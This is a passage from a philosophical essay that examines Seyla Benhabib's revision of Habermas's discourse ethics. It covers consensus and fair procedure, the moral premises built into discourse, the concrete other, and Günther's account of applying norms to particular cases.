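4. So U, which tells people to consider the effects on everyone's interests, adds no test that a norm has not already faced.

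Benhabib and Habermas disagree about step 2. Frateschi reports that Benhabib was already arguing in 1986 that a rule admitting everyone who can speak and act presupposes a strong commitment to equality, which people acquire in particular cultures rather than by analysing argument in general. Habermas wanted the rules to be free of moral content so that he could derive a moral principle from them. Because Benhabib includes the moral content from the start, she has no such principle left to derive.

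In 1994 she gave two reasons for rejecting U: its derivation remained problematic, and it blurs the line between discourse ethics and utilitarianism, the theory that judges actions by how much well-being they produce. The second complaint is unfair as it stands. A utilitarian may let large benefits to many people outweigh a serious loss to one, whereas U lets that one person say no.

However, U and utilitarianism both direct attention to what happens to people's interests. Suppose a country's post office copies every letter and locks the copies away. Everybody knows, nobody ever reads the copies, and after twenty years hardly anyone minds. A woman objects that her letters are nobody else's business. She is complaining about how the state treats her, not about any consequence for her. Under D she can simply say this, but under the 1983 version of U, which Benhabib quotes, she would first have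 to describe it as an effect on her interests. Habermas's later version adds people's "value-orientations", which makes it easier for her to raise this objection, so Benhabib's complaint applies less to that version.

Habermas would still lose a good deal by dropping U. His D covers both laws and moral norms, so he would need another way to distinguish them. He would also lose the definite question that participants have to answer under U, and the principle that rules out the elder's appeal to the ancestors.

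Benhabib can answer the elder without U by saying that he fails to respect the daughters as equals. But D is then sufficient only once she has built equality into the discourse. She has moved most of U's content into the rules of discourse, so she has not shown that moral argument can do without that content.

### Two fair conversations with opposite results

Benhabib's requirement is weaker than consensus, so more norms should be able to meet it, including norms that contradict each other. For example, the people of two islands might each discuss what surgeons may do with the organs of the dead. On each island, patients waiting for a kidney, bereaved families, surgeons and priests all speak, and they reverse perspectives as well as people can. The eastern islanders conclude that surgeons may take organs from anyone who died without having refused. The western islanders conclude that surgeons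 may take organs only from people who consented while alive. On both islands a minority remains unconvinced but admits that the discussion was reasonable and fair.

If a reasonable and fair procedure is sufficient for moral validity, each island's norm is valid on that island, as with the two valleys that disagreed about branding. But suppose a man from the western island dies on holiday in the east, having neither agreed nor refused to donate his organs. The surgeon thinks it would be wrong to let a patient die for want of a kidney that nobody is using. The widow thinks it would be wrong to use her husband's body because he said nothing. Both are making a claim about what people owe one another anywhere, so pointing out which island they are on does not settle their disagreement.

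In her 1994 reply, Benhabib affirms that claims to validity reach beyond the context in which people make them. She also insists that genesis and validity are different, so how we came to hold a view does not settle whether we are justified in holding it. She was defending her account of reason, but the same distinction is awkward for anyone who thinks a norm is valid because it came out of the right conversation.

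Benhabib might say instead that neither conversation was fair, because each excluded people from the other island whom the norm would also affect. This is a good criticism, and it gives the islanders a reason to meet. But the same problem can arise in a single meeting. Perhaps the joint assembly would adopt the eastern norm if a dying patient spoke first, and the western norm if a widow did. Someone has to speak first, and it would be odd if the morality of transplants depended on who it was.

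The best answer is that each island has good grounds for accepting its norm for now, but the two norms cannot both be valid. The islanders accept their norms partly because of what they have heard, so news of the other island's result should reduce their confidence. They ought to find out what persuaded the others. This inquiry fits Benhabib's view because her conversation never ends, whereas someone who took a fair result as final would have to treat the disagreement as merely a difference between two communities.

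The islands may also find that they disagree about less than they thought. Both could accept the norm that people must have an easy way to record their wishes and that surgeons must follow those wishes. Either rule for people who leave no instructions might then be a legitimate law, and visitors could learn which one applied. A fair procedure can support different laws in different places without making contradictory moral norms valid.

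The same approach would not help much if one island had voted to brand thieves. Benhabib can say that people who really reversed perspectives would not have done it, but then she is judging the conversation by its result, as the defender of a flawless discourse did earlier. A suggestion in the first chapter of *Situating the Self* gives her a better argument. Participants can ask what moral conversation requires if it is to continue, as well as what everyone would agree to. A man branded on the face will not speak as an equal in the next discussion, and others will not listen to him as one. This is a reason against branding even if everybody, including the thief, has accepted it.

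This argument gives the right result, but its explanation of why branding is wrong seems strange. Branding a man on his deathbed would still be terrible, even though he will not take part in any further discussion. The argument works best for silencing, deception and intimidation, where the damage to the conversation is itself a large part of the wrong.

### When the conversation ends in disagreement

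Sometimes a fair conversation doesn't lead to any norm. The people of a country might argue for years about whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life. They could listen to patients, nurses, disabled people who fear pressure to die, and relatives who watched someone die in pain. At the end they might still be as divided as before, though they would understand one another much better.

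Benhabib's answer for the legislators, which Matos quotes in Dissonância, is that societies with many different values should seek agreement in their procedures for reaching and revising convictions, not in the convictions themselves. The citizens may all accept that parliament should vote, that no doctor should have to take part, and that the law should come up for review in five years. The resulting law can be legitimate even for those who think it permits a wrong. Benhabib later thought she should have separated such principles of justice from morality more clearly in *Situating the Self*. She writes that principles of justice are rules for living together that people can agree on when they know they will not agree about the good life.

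The norms that make the conversation possible also remain in force despite the disagreement. Doctors must not lie to patients about their prospects, and nobody may threaten a nurse for what she said in the debate. But the participants already accepted most of these norms before the discussion, so it can hardly have established them.

This leaves the original question open. A doctor whose patient has asked for help tonight learns from Benhabib's procedure whether the law permits it and that she should listen carefully to the patient and the family, but not whether helping would be right. There may be a right answer even though people have failed to agree on one, but the discussion has given nobody grounds for announcing it on everyone's behalf. The doctor may still form her own judgement, as Rehg allowed, as long as she remains open to correction.

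Keeping the conversation open also favors those who support the existing law, since they can keep it in place by asking for more discussion. If the law forbids doctors to help, patients cannot get help while the discussion continues. If the law permits it, some people who would have changed their minds may die in that time. Habermas faces the same difficulty, but Benhabib makes openness central to her account, so she has more need of rules about when to stop talking and decide.

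### How much fairness establishes

The island example shows that a reasonable and fair procedure is not sufficient for moral validity. Such a procedure does not seem to be necessary either. A norm against beating children can bind a household that has never discussed it. Benhabib's position allows for this. She makes real participation a precondition of legitimacy for the norms of a whole society, but in personal life she accepts that a father who considers his children's standpoint as well as his own may act with moral worth without any discussion. She does not have to say in either case that a norm became valid when the conversation happened.

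The procedure therefore gives people grounds for provisionally accepting a norm, and those grounds are stronger the better they carried it out. The quality of actual conversations matters more for Benhabib than for Habermas, who can admit that a real meeting was poor and appeal to what people would agree to in a better one. Benhabib needs the actual process to be good if she relies on it instead of on an ideal result.

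Abbott, a sociologist, doubts that such processes are common. He cites research in which people are less likely to take account of information when a woman shares it than when a man does. He also discusses one of Benhabib's examples. She thought that people could in principle, under fair conditions, reach a reasonable agreement that it was wrong to let refugees die at sea. Given European migration politics since 2015, Abbott finds even the idea of such an agreement "sadly fictional".

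Abbott's evidence doesn't show that fairness is the wrong aim, and the research on women's contributions helps explain why some discussions are unfair. But his evidence is a serious problem for the phrase "ready to call reasonable and fair", because the men in the meetings he describes might sincerely call the procedure fair. Our readiness to call it fair is worth little if "we" are the people who dominated the discussion. If "we" are all the participants, then everybody must agree about the procedure, so consensus is still required.

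Benhabib also lets participants question the rules, writing in 2007 that anyone may "initiate reflection about the rules of discourse itself" (quoted in Abbott). This helps if the woman whose information the others ignored can point that out and they believe her, but less if they treat her complaint as they treated her information. It would be better to judge fairness by who spoke, who received an answer and whose proposals changed the result than by how fair the participants feel the discussion was.

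### Did Benhabib withdraw the weakening?

Ten years after *Situating the Self*, Benhabib seemed to return to the language of consensus. *The Claims of Culture* (2002), on cultural minorities in democracies, and *The Rights of Others* (2004), on migrants and citizenship, again tie the validity of norms and institutions to what everyone concerned could agree to in discourse. Readers who thought *Situating the Self* had replaced agreement with fair procedure might think she had changed her mind.

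But Benhabib never abandoned D. In 1986, according to Frateschi, she still held that the rational consensus of all concerned is the basis of normative validity, and in 1992 she made D the centre of her only test of universalizability. She weakened the goal of actual conversations and the conclusions people may draw when those conversations fall short of unanimity. Her later books restate D, which she had held all along, so they do not withdraw this weakening, but they make it harder to believe that she ever meant a fair procedure to be enough for validity.

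Benhabib (2006) also keeps the conversation open in her later book *Another Cosmopolitanism*. She discusses disputes about headscarves and about German voting laws as examples of "democratic iterations", public arguments in which people change what rights mean as they repeat claims about them. She sees such changes as part of how a democracy works, whereas someone who expected a final consensus on the meaning of religious freedom would regard them as a sign that the discussion had not finished.

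A formulation from 2011, quoted by Abbott, comes closest to restoring a veto. It gives each person a right "to accept as legitimate only those norms" of whose validity "she has been convinced with reasons". If a norm had to convince everyone to be valid, Ivar could again keep the ban on maiming from being valid. But the sentence is about what others may demand of him. They may stop him from maiming a thief, but they owe him reasons and may not require him to say he finds them convincing. Read this way, the formulation is compatible with the weaker requirement of 1992, because Ivar keeps his right to dissent and to reopen the discussion, while his neighbours can rely on the ban in the meantime.

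The two halves of Benhabib's theory are compatible if D describes what a valid norm would have to be like and a fair conversation gives people the best available grounds for thinking they have found one. The "could" in D must then mean that everyone would have good enough reason to agree, not that everyone would eventually agree. Benhabib does not put it this way, and this reading brings her closer to the epistemic view of agreement than her talk of generating norms through conversation suggests. But it explains how she can call universal consensus an illusion and still test norms by whether everyone could accept them.

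## The moral assumptions built into a fair procedure

Benhabib tests norms by a conversation that is reasonable and fair, so she has to know what fairness is before the conversation begins. This exposes her, and Habermas too, to a charge of circularity, which one can set out in five steps:

1. A procedure can make a norm valid only if the procedure is fair.
2. A procedure for settling norms is fair only if it treats everyone concerned as an equal.
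3. That people ought to treat one another as equals is itself a moral norm.
4. This norm must already be valid before the procedure can make any other norm valid.
5. So at least one moral norm is valid without the procedure.

Step 1 is hard to deny. If the landholding men of the village vote on inheritance without the daughters, their vote does not make the result right. People can disagree about what equal treatment involves in step 2, but anyone who wants some people's objections to count for less needs a justification from outside the procedure.

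One objection to step 3 is that equal speaking rights might be nothing more than rules of arguing, just as chess players take turns and start with the same pieces without having to believe in human equality. Habermas hoped for something like this when he tried to derive equality from argument itself. But the equality of chess players ends with the game, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to play.

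Step 4 would fail if some other procedure could establish the norm of equality. A founding assembly might vote on whether to treat people as equals, but someone would first have to decide who belongs to it and whether their votes count equally. An earlier assembly could decide that, but it would face the same question.

The objection therefore succeeds against the view that *all* moral norms get their validity from a procedure. It is weaker against the epistemic reading, which treats agreement only as evidence that a norm is valid. A thermometer has to be accurate for us to learn the temperature from it, but nobody expects it to establish its own accuracy. People who hold this reading still have to explain why they trust a procedure built on equality.

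### Benhabib's openly moral premises

Benhabib accepts the conclusion. In her 1994 reply to critics, she writes that the moral content of discourse ethics was either presupposed from the start or brought in later unacknowledged. She prefers to state it at the outset, as two principles. Universal respect entitles everyone able to speak and act to take part in the moral conversation. Egalitarian reciprocity gives them all the same rights to raise a topic, ask and answer questions, and call for a discussion of the conversation's rules. She says no discourse can have established these principles, since every practical discourse relies on them.

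Benhabib does not derive these assumptions from reason as such. All communities practise reciprocity towards some people, perhaps kin or fellow believers. In a passage that Abbott quotes, she says that modern ethical theories differ from earlier ones in extending reciprocity to all beings capable of speech and action. People won this extension through long political struggles and still dispute what it requires.

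Benhabib does not see the history as one of steady progress. She suggests that as the ideal of equality spread, people who wanted to discriminate needed new excuses, because they could no longer easily call inequality natural or God's will. After the French Revolution, for example, antisemites could no longer rely on the old accusation that the Jews had killed Christ, and turned to theories of race. Abbott finds this "facile and disappointing" as a response to the racism and colonialism of modern Europe. He points to critics who argue that Europeans used the ideal of universal reason to justify subjugating other people. In any case, Benhabib herself distinguishes genesis from validity, so the history of how people came to believe in equality does not show that they are right to believe in it.

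Benhabib admits that her position is circular but calls the circle unavoidable rather than vicious. She takes this from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Someone reading a difficult poem starts with a guess about the whole, reads each line with that guess in mind, and changes it when a line doesn't fit. People can correct their idea of equality in a similar way. A parish council might assume that equal participation means three minutes for every speaker. A man with a stammer points out that he can say only a third as much as the others in that time, and the council changes the rule. Its members have legitimately used one understanding of equality to reach a better one.

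The circularity is harmless for people who accept equality and want to know what it requires. But if someone asks why he should treat the man with the stammer as an equal at all, we must answer him, like the village elder, with a moral argument.

Benhabib also says that participants can challenge the two principles within the conversation. Abbott doubts that the conversation is this open. She distinguishes "postconventional" moralities, whose adherents are prepared to question any norm, from "conventional" ones, whose adherents regard a norm as right because it belongs to their way of life. She thinks the second group break off justification too early. Abbott cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose research in many countries found that people commonly reason from tradition, sanctity and authority, and that reasoning without them is typical of educated, rich and Westernised people.

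Haidt's findings concern how people reason, not how they should, but they matter for a procedure that is supposed to include everyone. A nun who thinks life is sacred can take part in Benhabib's conversation without giving up her belief, but she has to let others question it. This may be harder for her than it is for an atheist to hear his views on taxation questioned.

### Can participants vote reciprocity away?

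Suppose all two hundred adults in a religious settlement discuss whether women should still be allowed to speak in its assembly. Everyone, including every woman, sincerely agrees that from next year only men may speak.

Abbott quotes Benhabib's argument in *Situating the Self* that people who defend inequality must, if they want their position to be rational, win the assent of those they would treat unequally. They therefore have to let those people into the conversation, where they can refuse. If they refuse, the position is irrational by this standard, and if its defenders shut them out to prevent a refusal, it is unjust. Abbott answers that many racists don't care whether they convince anybody, and that others don't think of themselves as racists. He is right about racists, but Benhabib's argument is about whether inequality can be justified, and people who don't try to justify it haven't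 shown that it can be.

The settlement is a harder case for Benhabib because the men let the women take part and the women agreed. She could reply that the girls who will grow up there have not agreed and will never have the chance to refuse. Her point about what a conversation needs in order to continue also applies, because it distinguishes criticising reciprocity from abolishing it. Anyone may argue in the assembly that equality is a mistake, and someone else can answer the following week, but once the women have lost the right to speak, a woman who changes her mind can no longer say so.

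These are good reasons against the decision. But if they are sound, the women's right to speak was valid before the vote and is still valid after it, even though everyone voted to end that right. Participants can challenge reciprocity in argument, and may learn that they had misunderstood it, but its validity therefore cannot depend on how the discussion ends.

### Rawls and Heller on substantive values

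If participants have to accept equality before they deliberate, they may have to accept other values too. Habermas resisted this idea, especially in his theory of democracy, which he called "strictly procedural". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought his theory was more modest than Rawls's because it leaves citizens to work out their rights for themselves. He complained that Rawls designed the basic norms of society "on the drafting table".

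In his 1995 reply to Habermas, Rawls denied that any theory of justice could be purely procedural. He argued that, apart from special cases such as gambling, the justice of a procedure depends partly on whether its outcomes are likely to be just. For instance, if rules of evidence regularly led courts to convict the innocent, we would stop calling the trials fair.

Habermas's own theory supports Rawls. It yields five kinds of basic rights, among them equal individual liberties, equal opportunities to take part in politics, and the living conditions people need to use their other rights. Habermas calls the first three of the five "unsaturated placeholders", which citizens have to fill in according to their circumstances. Yet citizens could not interpret the right to equal liberty as allowing serfdom, so the theory limits their choices from the start.

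Benhabib had already used a similar argument against Rawls. Rawls wanted a conception of justice that relied only on ideas present in the public culture of a democracy. She replied that every theory of procedure, including his, needs "substantive" presuppositions about the self, reason and society, and that people must be able to challenge these presuppositions too.

In *Beyond Justice* (1987), the Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller observes that people defend a disputed value by appealing to a higher one. If they share a highest value, they can check whether each disputed value is compatible with it, and someone whose value fails the test can give it up because they see why it fails. Without a shared highest value, they have no such test, and they may reach a compromise but not a rational consensus. Participants in the procedure must therefore agree on at least one substantive value before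 they begin.

Heller thinks that without such a value, U tests only whether people are willing to accept a norm's consequences. Everyone in a community might freely agree to abandon all people over sixty in the desert, and be ready to go there themselves at that age. This norm would pass U, and Heller says it sounds absurd only because we already accept life and freedom as universal values. She adds that "accepting a norm freely" is very different from accepting one that makes people free.

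Appealing to equality does not help much here. Everyone had a say, and the norm treats everyone alike, since all who live long enough will turn sixty. The discussion followed Benhabib's two principles, yet the result is appalling. This is not mainly because the old will have no voice in later discussions.

Heller therefore adds a condition to U. Everyone must also be able to accept a norm's claim to realise the universal values of "freedom and/or life", and the norm must realise them more fully than the alternatives would. She applies this only to laws and other social and political norms. For example, if a community is short of water, the value of life gives priority to drinking water for people and animals and to the survival of necessary vegetation. Nobody may dismiss a swimming pool owner's need, but he can freely decide that hygiene matters more than his pleasure.

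Heller's principle joins respect for freedom and respect for life with "and/or" but does not rank them, which is a problem when they conflict. If a woman of sixty wants to walk into the desert because her religion requires it, respect for her freedom is a reason to let her go and respect for life is a reason to stop her. Heller also holds that the participants must treat their highest value as self-evident. Benhabib's approach is better here, because people who disagree about the woman need to discuss what they mean by respect for life. But Heller is right that a procedure can treat everybody equally and still need a further moral standard.

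### The generalized and the concrete other

Participants who accept all these values still have to apply them to particular people, and Benhabib thinks they can see one another in two ways. From the standpoint of the generalized other, each person has the same moral rights as everyone else, a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. From the standpoint of the concrete other, each is a unique individual with a life history, a temperament, talents, needs and limitations.

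Benhabib criticizes universalist theories from Kant to Rawls for describing other people only as generalized others, that is, as bearers of equal rights. The other person then disappears as someone distinct from me. Suppose a hospital proposes that every nurse work one night in four, and Marta, one of the nurses, wants to know whether her colleague Ruth could accept this. If Marta thinks of Ruth only as a bearer of equal rights, she knows nothing about Ruth that isn't also true of herself, so imagining herself in Ruth's place will only give her own answer. She has to know that Ruth has epilepsy and that lack of sleep brings on her seizures. Taking another person's perspective is worthwhile only because people differ, so a theory that leaves out the differences makes it pointless.

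The American philosopher James Sterba defended Rawls against this objection by suggesting that people in the original position might know all about the concrete individuals in their society, but not which of them they are. They would lack only the knowledge that would bias their choice or prevent unanimity. Benhabib replied that no theorist can tell in advance what knowledge that is. People have to say for themselves which of their differences they want others to respect or take into account. Ruth might want the rota to allow for her epilepsy, or she might prefer that nobody mention it.

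Benhabib concedes to Sterba that the rules of a society's main institutions must be stated from the standpoint of the generalized other. She places the two standpoints on a continuum, from the respect due to everyone to the care we owe family and friends. Nancy Fraser, another feminist critic of Habermas, doubts that an argument for dialogue leads to an ethic of care, since people in politics mostly do not know one another intimately. This is a fair point, but Benhabib's main claim does not require intimacy. For example, a benefits clerk can ask a claimant why she never comes on Tuesdays without becoming her friend.

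Abbott reports a different complaint, that Benhabib lets people consider the concrete other only within limits set by the generalized other. Benhabib has good reason for these limits. A bully often knows his victim's history and weaknesses. Knowing what makes people different can help someone respect them or hurt them, so participants need the principle of equal respect to decide how to use that knowledge.

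It is less clear whether the charge applies to Habermas. Finlayson (2013), in *Women and the standpoint of concrete others*, questions whether it makes sense to speak of a standpoint of the concrete other that is separate from and opposed to that of the generalized other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Habermas's participants already exchange perspectives with concrete people, because they would gain nothing by exchanging them with people in general. *Particularity and Perspective Taking* (2004) also defends Habermas, arguing that his theory meets many of the demands of feminist moral philosophers.

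Finlayson's reply seems right about the procedure. Under Habermas's rules, Ruth could speak about her epilepsy as freely as in Benhabib's conversation. But Benhabib also objects that Habermas's distinction between justice and the good life keeps family life and housework out of discussions of justice, as they traditionally have been. A woman who nurses her father alone may call her brother ungenerous, while he insists that he is within his rights. For Benhabib this is a moral dispute. Habermas could treat it as one too if the sister proposed a general norm for sharing such care, so he and Benhabib disagree less than one would expect from the charge about the vanishing other.

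### Young on people in very different positions

We may know that another person is different from us and still be unable to imagine being her. In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, Young (1997) returns to her dispute with Benhabib about reversing perspectives. In *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, La Caze (2020) explains Young's view that we cannot understand other people's experiences by imagining ourselves in their place. For Young, reciprocity expresses moral respect, but it is asymmetrical because people's life histories and social positions vary so greatly.

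When a man who can walk tries to imagine using a wheelchair, he will probably imagine suddenly losing the use of his legs, and feel grief and panic. A woman who has used a wheelchair since childhood has had no such loss. She may be thinking about high kerbs, or about people who speak to her companion instead of to her. The man has imagined being in her position, but with his own past rather than hers. If he concludes that her life must be hardly worth living, his sympathy has led him into a serious mistake.

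Benhabib's example of a teacher who anticipates what will puzzle a pupil does not meet this objection, because the teacher was once a pupil herself. The man needs to ask the woman, and to believe her when her answer differs from what he imagined. Young's objection therefore counts strongly against enlarged thinking done alone, but it supports Habermas's and Benhabib's demand for real conversation. It would threaten that demand only if people could not learn about others' lives by being told about them, in which case there would also be little point in telling them about oppression.

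The objection also does not refute the principle of equal respect. Because their experiences differ, the man ought to trust the woman's account of her life over his own guess, and she has the same duty when he describes his. Huntington (2016) similarly concludes in *Asymmetrical reciprocity and practical agency* that people need both symmetry and asymmetry to recognise each other fully as moral agents.

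Young describes the right attitude to others in terms of wonder and the gift. La Caze finds problems in this and argues that self-respect complicates Young's account. Conversations between people of unequal power show why. A cleaner should perhaps listen to her employer's reasons for paying her so little, but she doesn't have to approach them with wonder, and self-respect may require her to tell him they are bad.

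### Beings who are affected but cannot argue

The discourse principle refers to everyone a norm affects, but many of the beings affected cannot speak. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if people can wrong it, whether or not it can do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "all affected" might include every moral patient, even the unborn.

Suppose a hospital lets surgeons operate on newborn babies without an anaesthetic, because this is cheaper and the babies will not remember it. Benhabib can object that universalism, as she defines it in 1994, demands respect for all human beings because they are human, including those who cannot speak. She also emphasises that every speaker was once an infant who survived only because others cared for her. We can usually ask what a child will be able to accept when she is older, but some of these babies will die within a week,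 and hurting them would be just as wrong. To work out what they "could" agree to, we would have to imagine them as beings of a very different kind. It is simpler to say that their pain is a reason against the norm, whether or not they could ever state it.

The same goes for animals, which will never become speakers we could consult later. If a hen counts among those affected, no norm about cages could satisfy D, because the hen cannot agree to anything as a participant in discourse. If it does not count, its suffering matters only when somebody who can speak takes it up. Benhabib chooses the second option. She writes that trees do not talk to us, and that it is always one of us who tries to make the rest notice something about nonhuman nature. Human advocates can represent animals in an advocatory discourse, and the participants can discuss both the advocates' standing and their recommendations.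 She sees no need for an ethics founded on nature, and argues that we should live differently with other species for the sake of our own future well-being.

This would be enough to protect many animals, but for the wrong reason. If everybody agreed that the hens' pain was unimportant, and the cages did people no harm, no participant in Benhabib's procedure would object, even though the hens would be in just as much pain. On the epistemic reading, an advocate who knows how hens behave when they are hurt provides evidence about an interest that already counts. Benhabib could say this too, but she would need a further moral premise about suffering, since universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity concern relations between speakers. She is free to add one because she no longer tries to derive morality from argument.

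People who will live two centuries from now fit D better, because they will be able to speak and argue. We can reasonably ask whether they could accept a norm that lets us bury nuclear waste where it may leak into their water. They cannot bargain with us or harm us, but egalitarian reciprocity does not depend on that, because it concerns equal standing, not exchanging favours.

Benhabib relies on people's freedom to reopen a question when a norm turns out badly. Future people can reopen the question of nuclear waste and condemn our answer, but by then it will be too late to keep the waste out of the water. If a norm permits irreparable damage, its defenders cannot excuse a doubtful decision by saying that it is open to revision.

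## From a general norm to a particular case

People who agree on equality, hold a fair conversation and settle on good norms can still find that two of those norms conflict. Suppose Walter, who drives a school bus, tells his friend Irene in confidence that his eyesight is failing. He has told nobody else, because he would lose his job. He intends to keep driving, and on Monday morning he will collect thirty-one children. One valid norm requires Irene to keep confidences, and another requires her to prevent serious harm to other people if she can.

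The participants who used U to test the norm of confidentiality added an exception for grave danger. Irene could invoke it, but she would still have to decide whether Walter's eyesight is bad enough for it to apply, and how long to plead with him before she tells anyone. The conflict is easier to see with the short norm, which has no exceptions.

The common criticism that general norms fail in such cases combines several complaints. Hegel thought that Kant's test cannot pick out the right norms. Kant noticed that no rule can supply the skill needed to apply it. Modern followers of Aristotle hold that a person knows what to do by seeing the case properly, and that no one can learn to do this from a procedure for testing norms. Only Hegel's complaint is directly about which norms are valid.

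### Hegel on the emptiness of the test

Kant discusses a man holding a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it. Kant argues that the man cannot will a law allowing people to keep such deposits, because then nobody would make any. Hegel asked what is contradictory about a world without deposits. Keeping the money contradicts something only if we assume that there ought to be property, and the test was supposed to work without such assumptions. In the *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel concluded that people could use this empty test to justify any conduct. The gossip's maxim defeated itself because nobody confides in people who pass everything on, but he could similarly reply that he would be happy with a world without secrets.

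Hegel also thought that the test rejects maxims it ought to accept. If everyone helped the poor, there might soon be no poor people left to help, so this maxim too would destroy the conditions for acting on it. A good reply on Kant's behalf is that someone who gives to the poor wants to relieve poverty and would succeed if everybody gave, whereas someone who makes a false promise wants a loan, which he would not get if everybody lied.

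In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas replied to the charge of emptiness. Participants in a discourse ask whether everyone could accept the consequences if people generally followed a norm, not whether the norm contains contradictions. They also bring their needs, quarrels and existing norms to the discourse. For example, parents already care about road accidents, and people with troubles already care about secrets, before a discourse begins. Heller's example of the old people in the desert suggests that participants also need some moral premises, but they can state these openly, as Benhabib does.

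This reply defends U against Hegel's objection, but it doesn't help Irene. Both of her norms passed the test because each protects something people have good reason to want, which is also why they can conflict.

### Kant's regress of rules

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant pointed out that someone who has a rule must still decide whether a case falls under it. If she needs a further rule to decide this, she will need another rule to apply that one, and so on. Irene might adopt the rule that a driver is dangerous if he cannot read a number plate at twenty metres. She tries it on Walter, who gets the plate right, but only after a long pause and a guess at one of the letters. It is unclear whether he has read it. If Irene added a rule about how long a driver may pause, she would still have to decide what counts as a guess.

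People do manage to apply rules, so Kant inferred that their ability to do so does not consist in knowing more rules. He called this ability judgement and thought that people can practise it but cannot be taught it. A doctor or judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder over a particular patient or defendant. Kant thought that examples help because they sharpen judgement.

The regress affects every rule, including rules of grammar and instructions for baking bread, so it is not a particular problem for discourse ethics. Nobody thinks a speed limit is invalid just because a police officer must judge whether a farm track counts as a road. But the regress does limit the help anyone can offer Irene. If a theory of application gives her only more rules, or a procedure for producing them, she must apply those too. Habermas seemed to accept this in 1983, since he left the application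 of norms to a practical good sense that the rules of discourse do not govern.

### The Aristotelian objection

Aristotle thinks that no formula can settle how angry a person should be, with whom or for how long, and that we have to perceive what the particular case requires. Someone who does this well has practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which she gets from upbringing and experience. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre revived this idea in *After Virtue* (1981), where he argues that routinely applying rules could not replace a virtuous person's judgement.

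The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer went further in *Truth and Method* (1960). He denied that we understand a norm completely before we apply it. A judge deciding an unusual case also learns something about what the law means. Similarly, Irene may not fully know what loyalty to a friend involves until she has to be loyal to Walter. In the regress, Irene has the whole rule and needs a way to connect it to the case, whereas Gadamer thinks that part of the rule's meaning is still missing.

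The Aristotelians are also interested in what happens before anyone thinks of a rule. Suppose instead that Walter tells Irene much less plainly. He jokes that the street lamps have grown haloes, hands her the menu and asks her to order for both of them. Another friend would laugh and choose the soup, but Irene thinks of the children and is frightened. She has to see that something is wrong before she can ask which norm applies, and a list of valid norms would not have made her see it.

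This describes very well how people come to have a moral problem, but it is less convincing about how they resolve one, because perception can go wrong. In a town where everybody despises informers, a kind and well-brought-up man might look at Walter's situation and see only a colleague in trouble. An Aristotelian can say that this man lacks wisdom, but the parents will want to convince him that he was wrong. To do that, they will have to say something general, perhaps that danger to a child matters just as much when a friend is causing it.

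Gadamer's claim would threaten the validity of norms if a norm had no content until someone applied it, because the participants in a discourse would then have nothing to agree on. But people who discuss confidences have plenty of familiar cases in mind, such as a neighbour's debts or a colleague's divorce. They know what they are accepting in those cases, even if they later learn more about the norm from Walter's case.

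### Günther's application discourse

In *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988), the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther proposed treating the application of norms, like their justification, as a matter for rational argument. He argues that most objections to moral and legal principles concern how people apply them and leave their validity intact. Habermas adopted the idea in *Justification and Application* (1993), arguing that participants justify norms for typical situations and need a separate discussion to determine which norm fits a particular case.

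Günther (2000), in *Uma concepção normativa de coerência para uma teoria discursiva da argumentação jurídica*, the Portuguese translation of an article from 1989, begins with an imaginary "perfect" norm. People with unlimited knowledge and time could go through every situation in which anyone would ever follow a norm and check how it would affect everyone's interests. If they then accepted the norm, no case could surprise them, and nobody would need to think about how to apply it. Real participants lack this knowledge and time, but Günther argues that they don't need them, because a norm does not have to be perfect to be valid.

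His evidence comes from ordinary moral thinking. Everybody can foresee that the duty to keep promises will sometimes conflict with the duty to help in an emergency, but nobody concludes that promises do not bind. We do reject a norm that allows people to break promises whenever it benefits them, and we do so because of effects we can foresee. The difference is that every application of this norm harms people who rely on promises, while the duty to keep promises harms somebody only when an emergency coincides with a promise. Günther therefore restricts the test of validity to circumstances that are the same in every case of application.

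On this view, participants in the discourse about confidences had to consider only that one person tells another something private and relies on her silence, so they could ignore the bus. Both of Irene's norms are valid, but each applies to her only *prima facie*, and other valid norms may outweigh it once she considers the rest of the situation. She finds out whether they do in an application discourse, where participants take the norms' validity as settled, describe the situation completely, and ask which norm is appropriate to it.

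Irene first has to find out how poor Walter's sight is, whether he drives in the dark, and whether an operation could help him. In *¿Qué discurso para la moral?* (1998), a critical study of the theory, Moral Soriano explains that such questions belong to an empirical discussion and that Günther does not expect moral argument to answer them. Irene must also check that the words of each norm fit the facts. Walter asked her to tell nobody, so this was a confidence, and a bus driver who cannot see the road endangers his passengers.

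Many accounts of rule-following would stop there, which Günther thinks is too soon. If Irene said only that Walter spoke in confidence and that one keeps confidences, her reasoning would be correct as far as it went. But it would rest on one feature of the situation, and a parent could ask why she had ignored the children. She has to justify selecting that feature too, so she needs to collect all the valid norms that any feature of the situation makes relevant and interpret them together as a coherent whole.

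Günther illustrates this with someone who has promised to go to Smith's party and then hears that his friend Jones is ill and needs him. He cannot treat the promise as void. He has to show how far the two duties are compatible in this case, for example by arguing that the institution of promising is not meant to stop people from saving lives. The result is a more specific norm, that one should break a trivial promise when a friend needs help in an emergency. Irene could argue that we protect confidences so that people can look for help without fear, and that Walter can still get help if his employer has his eyes tested. The norm that fits might then be that, if Walter refuses to stop driving, she should tell only the person who can take him off the road.

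Günther argues that norms which hold only *prima facie* still bind people, because they impose a burden of argument. Irene cannot pass over Walter's trust without giving a good reason, and she owes that reason to Walter in particular. Günther also defends starting from general norms rather than asking directly what everyone would accept in this one situation. Without general norms, he argues, people would begin every situation with a moral blank slate, and each norm would be valid for a single case.

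This rests on Günther's very ambitious assumption that all valid norms together would form a coherent system with exactly one appropriate answer to each situation, although he admits that nobody will ever complete it. Instead, people rely on what he calls paradigms. These are rankings of norms for familiar conflicts, such as the priority that a society gives to liberty or to equality, and they reflect a shared way of life. The law fixes some of these rankings in advance so that people can predict what courts will do. If Irene were Walter's doctor, for instance, a statute might tell her when she must report a patient who is unfit to drive, but there is no such code for friends.

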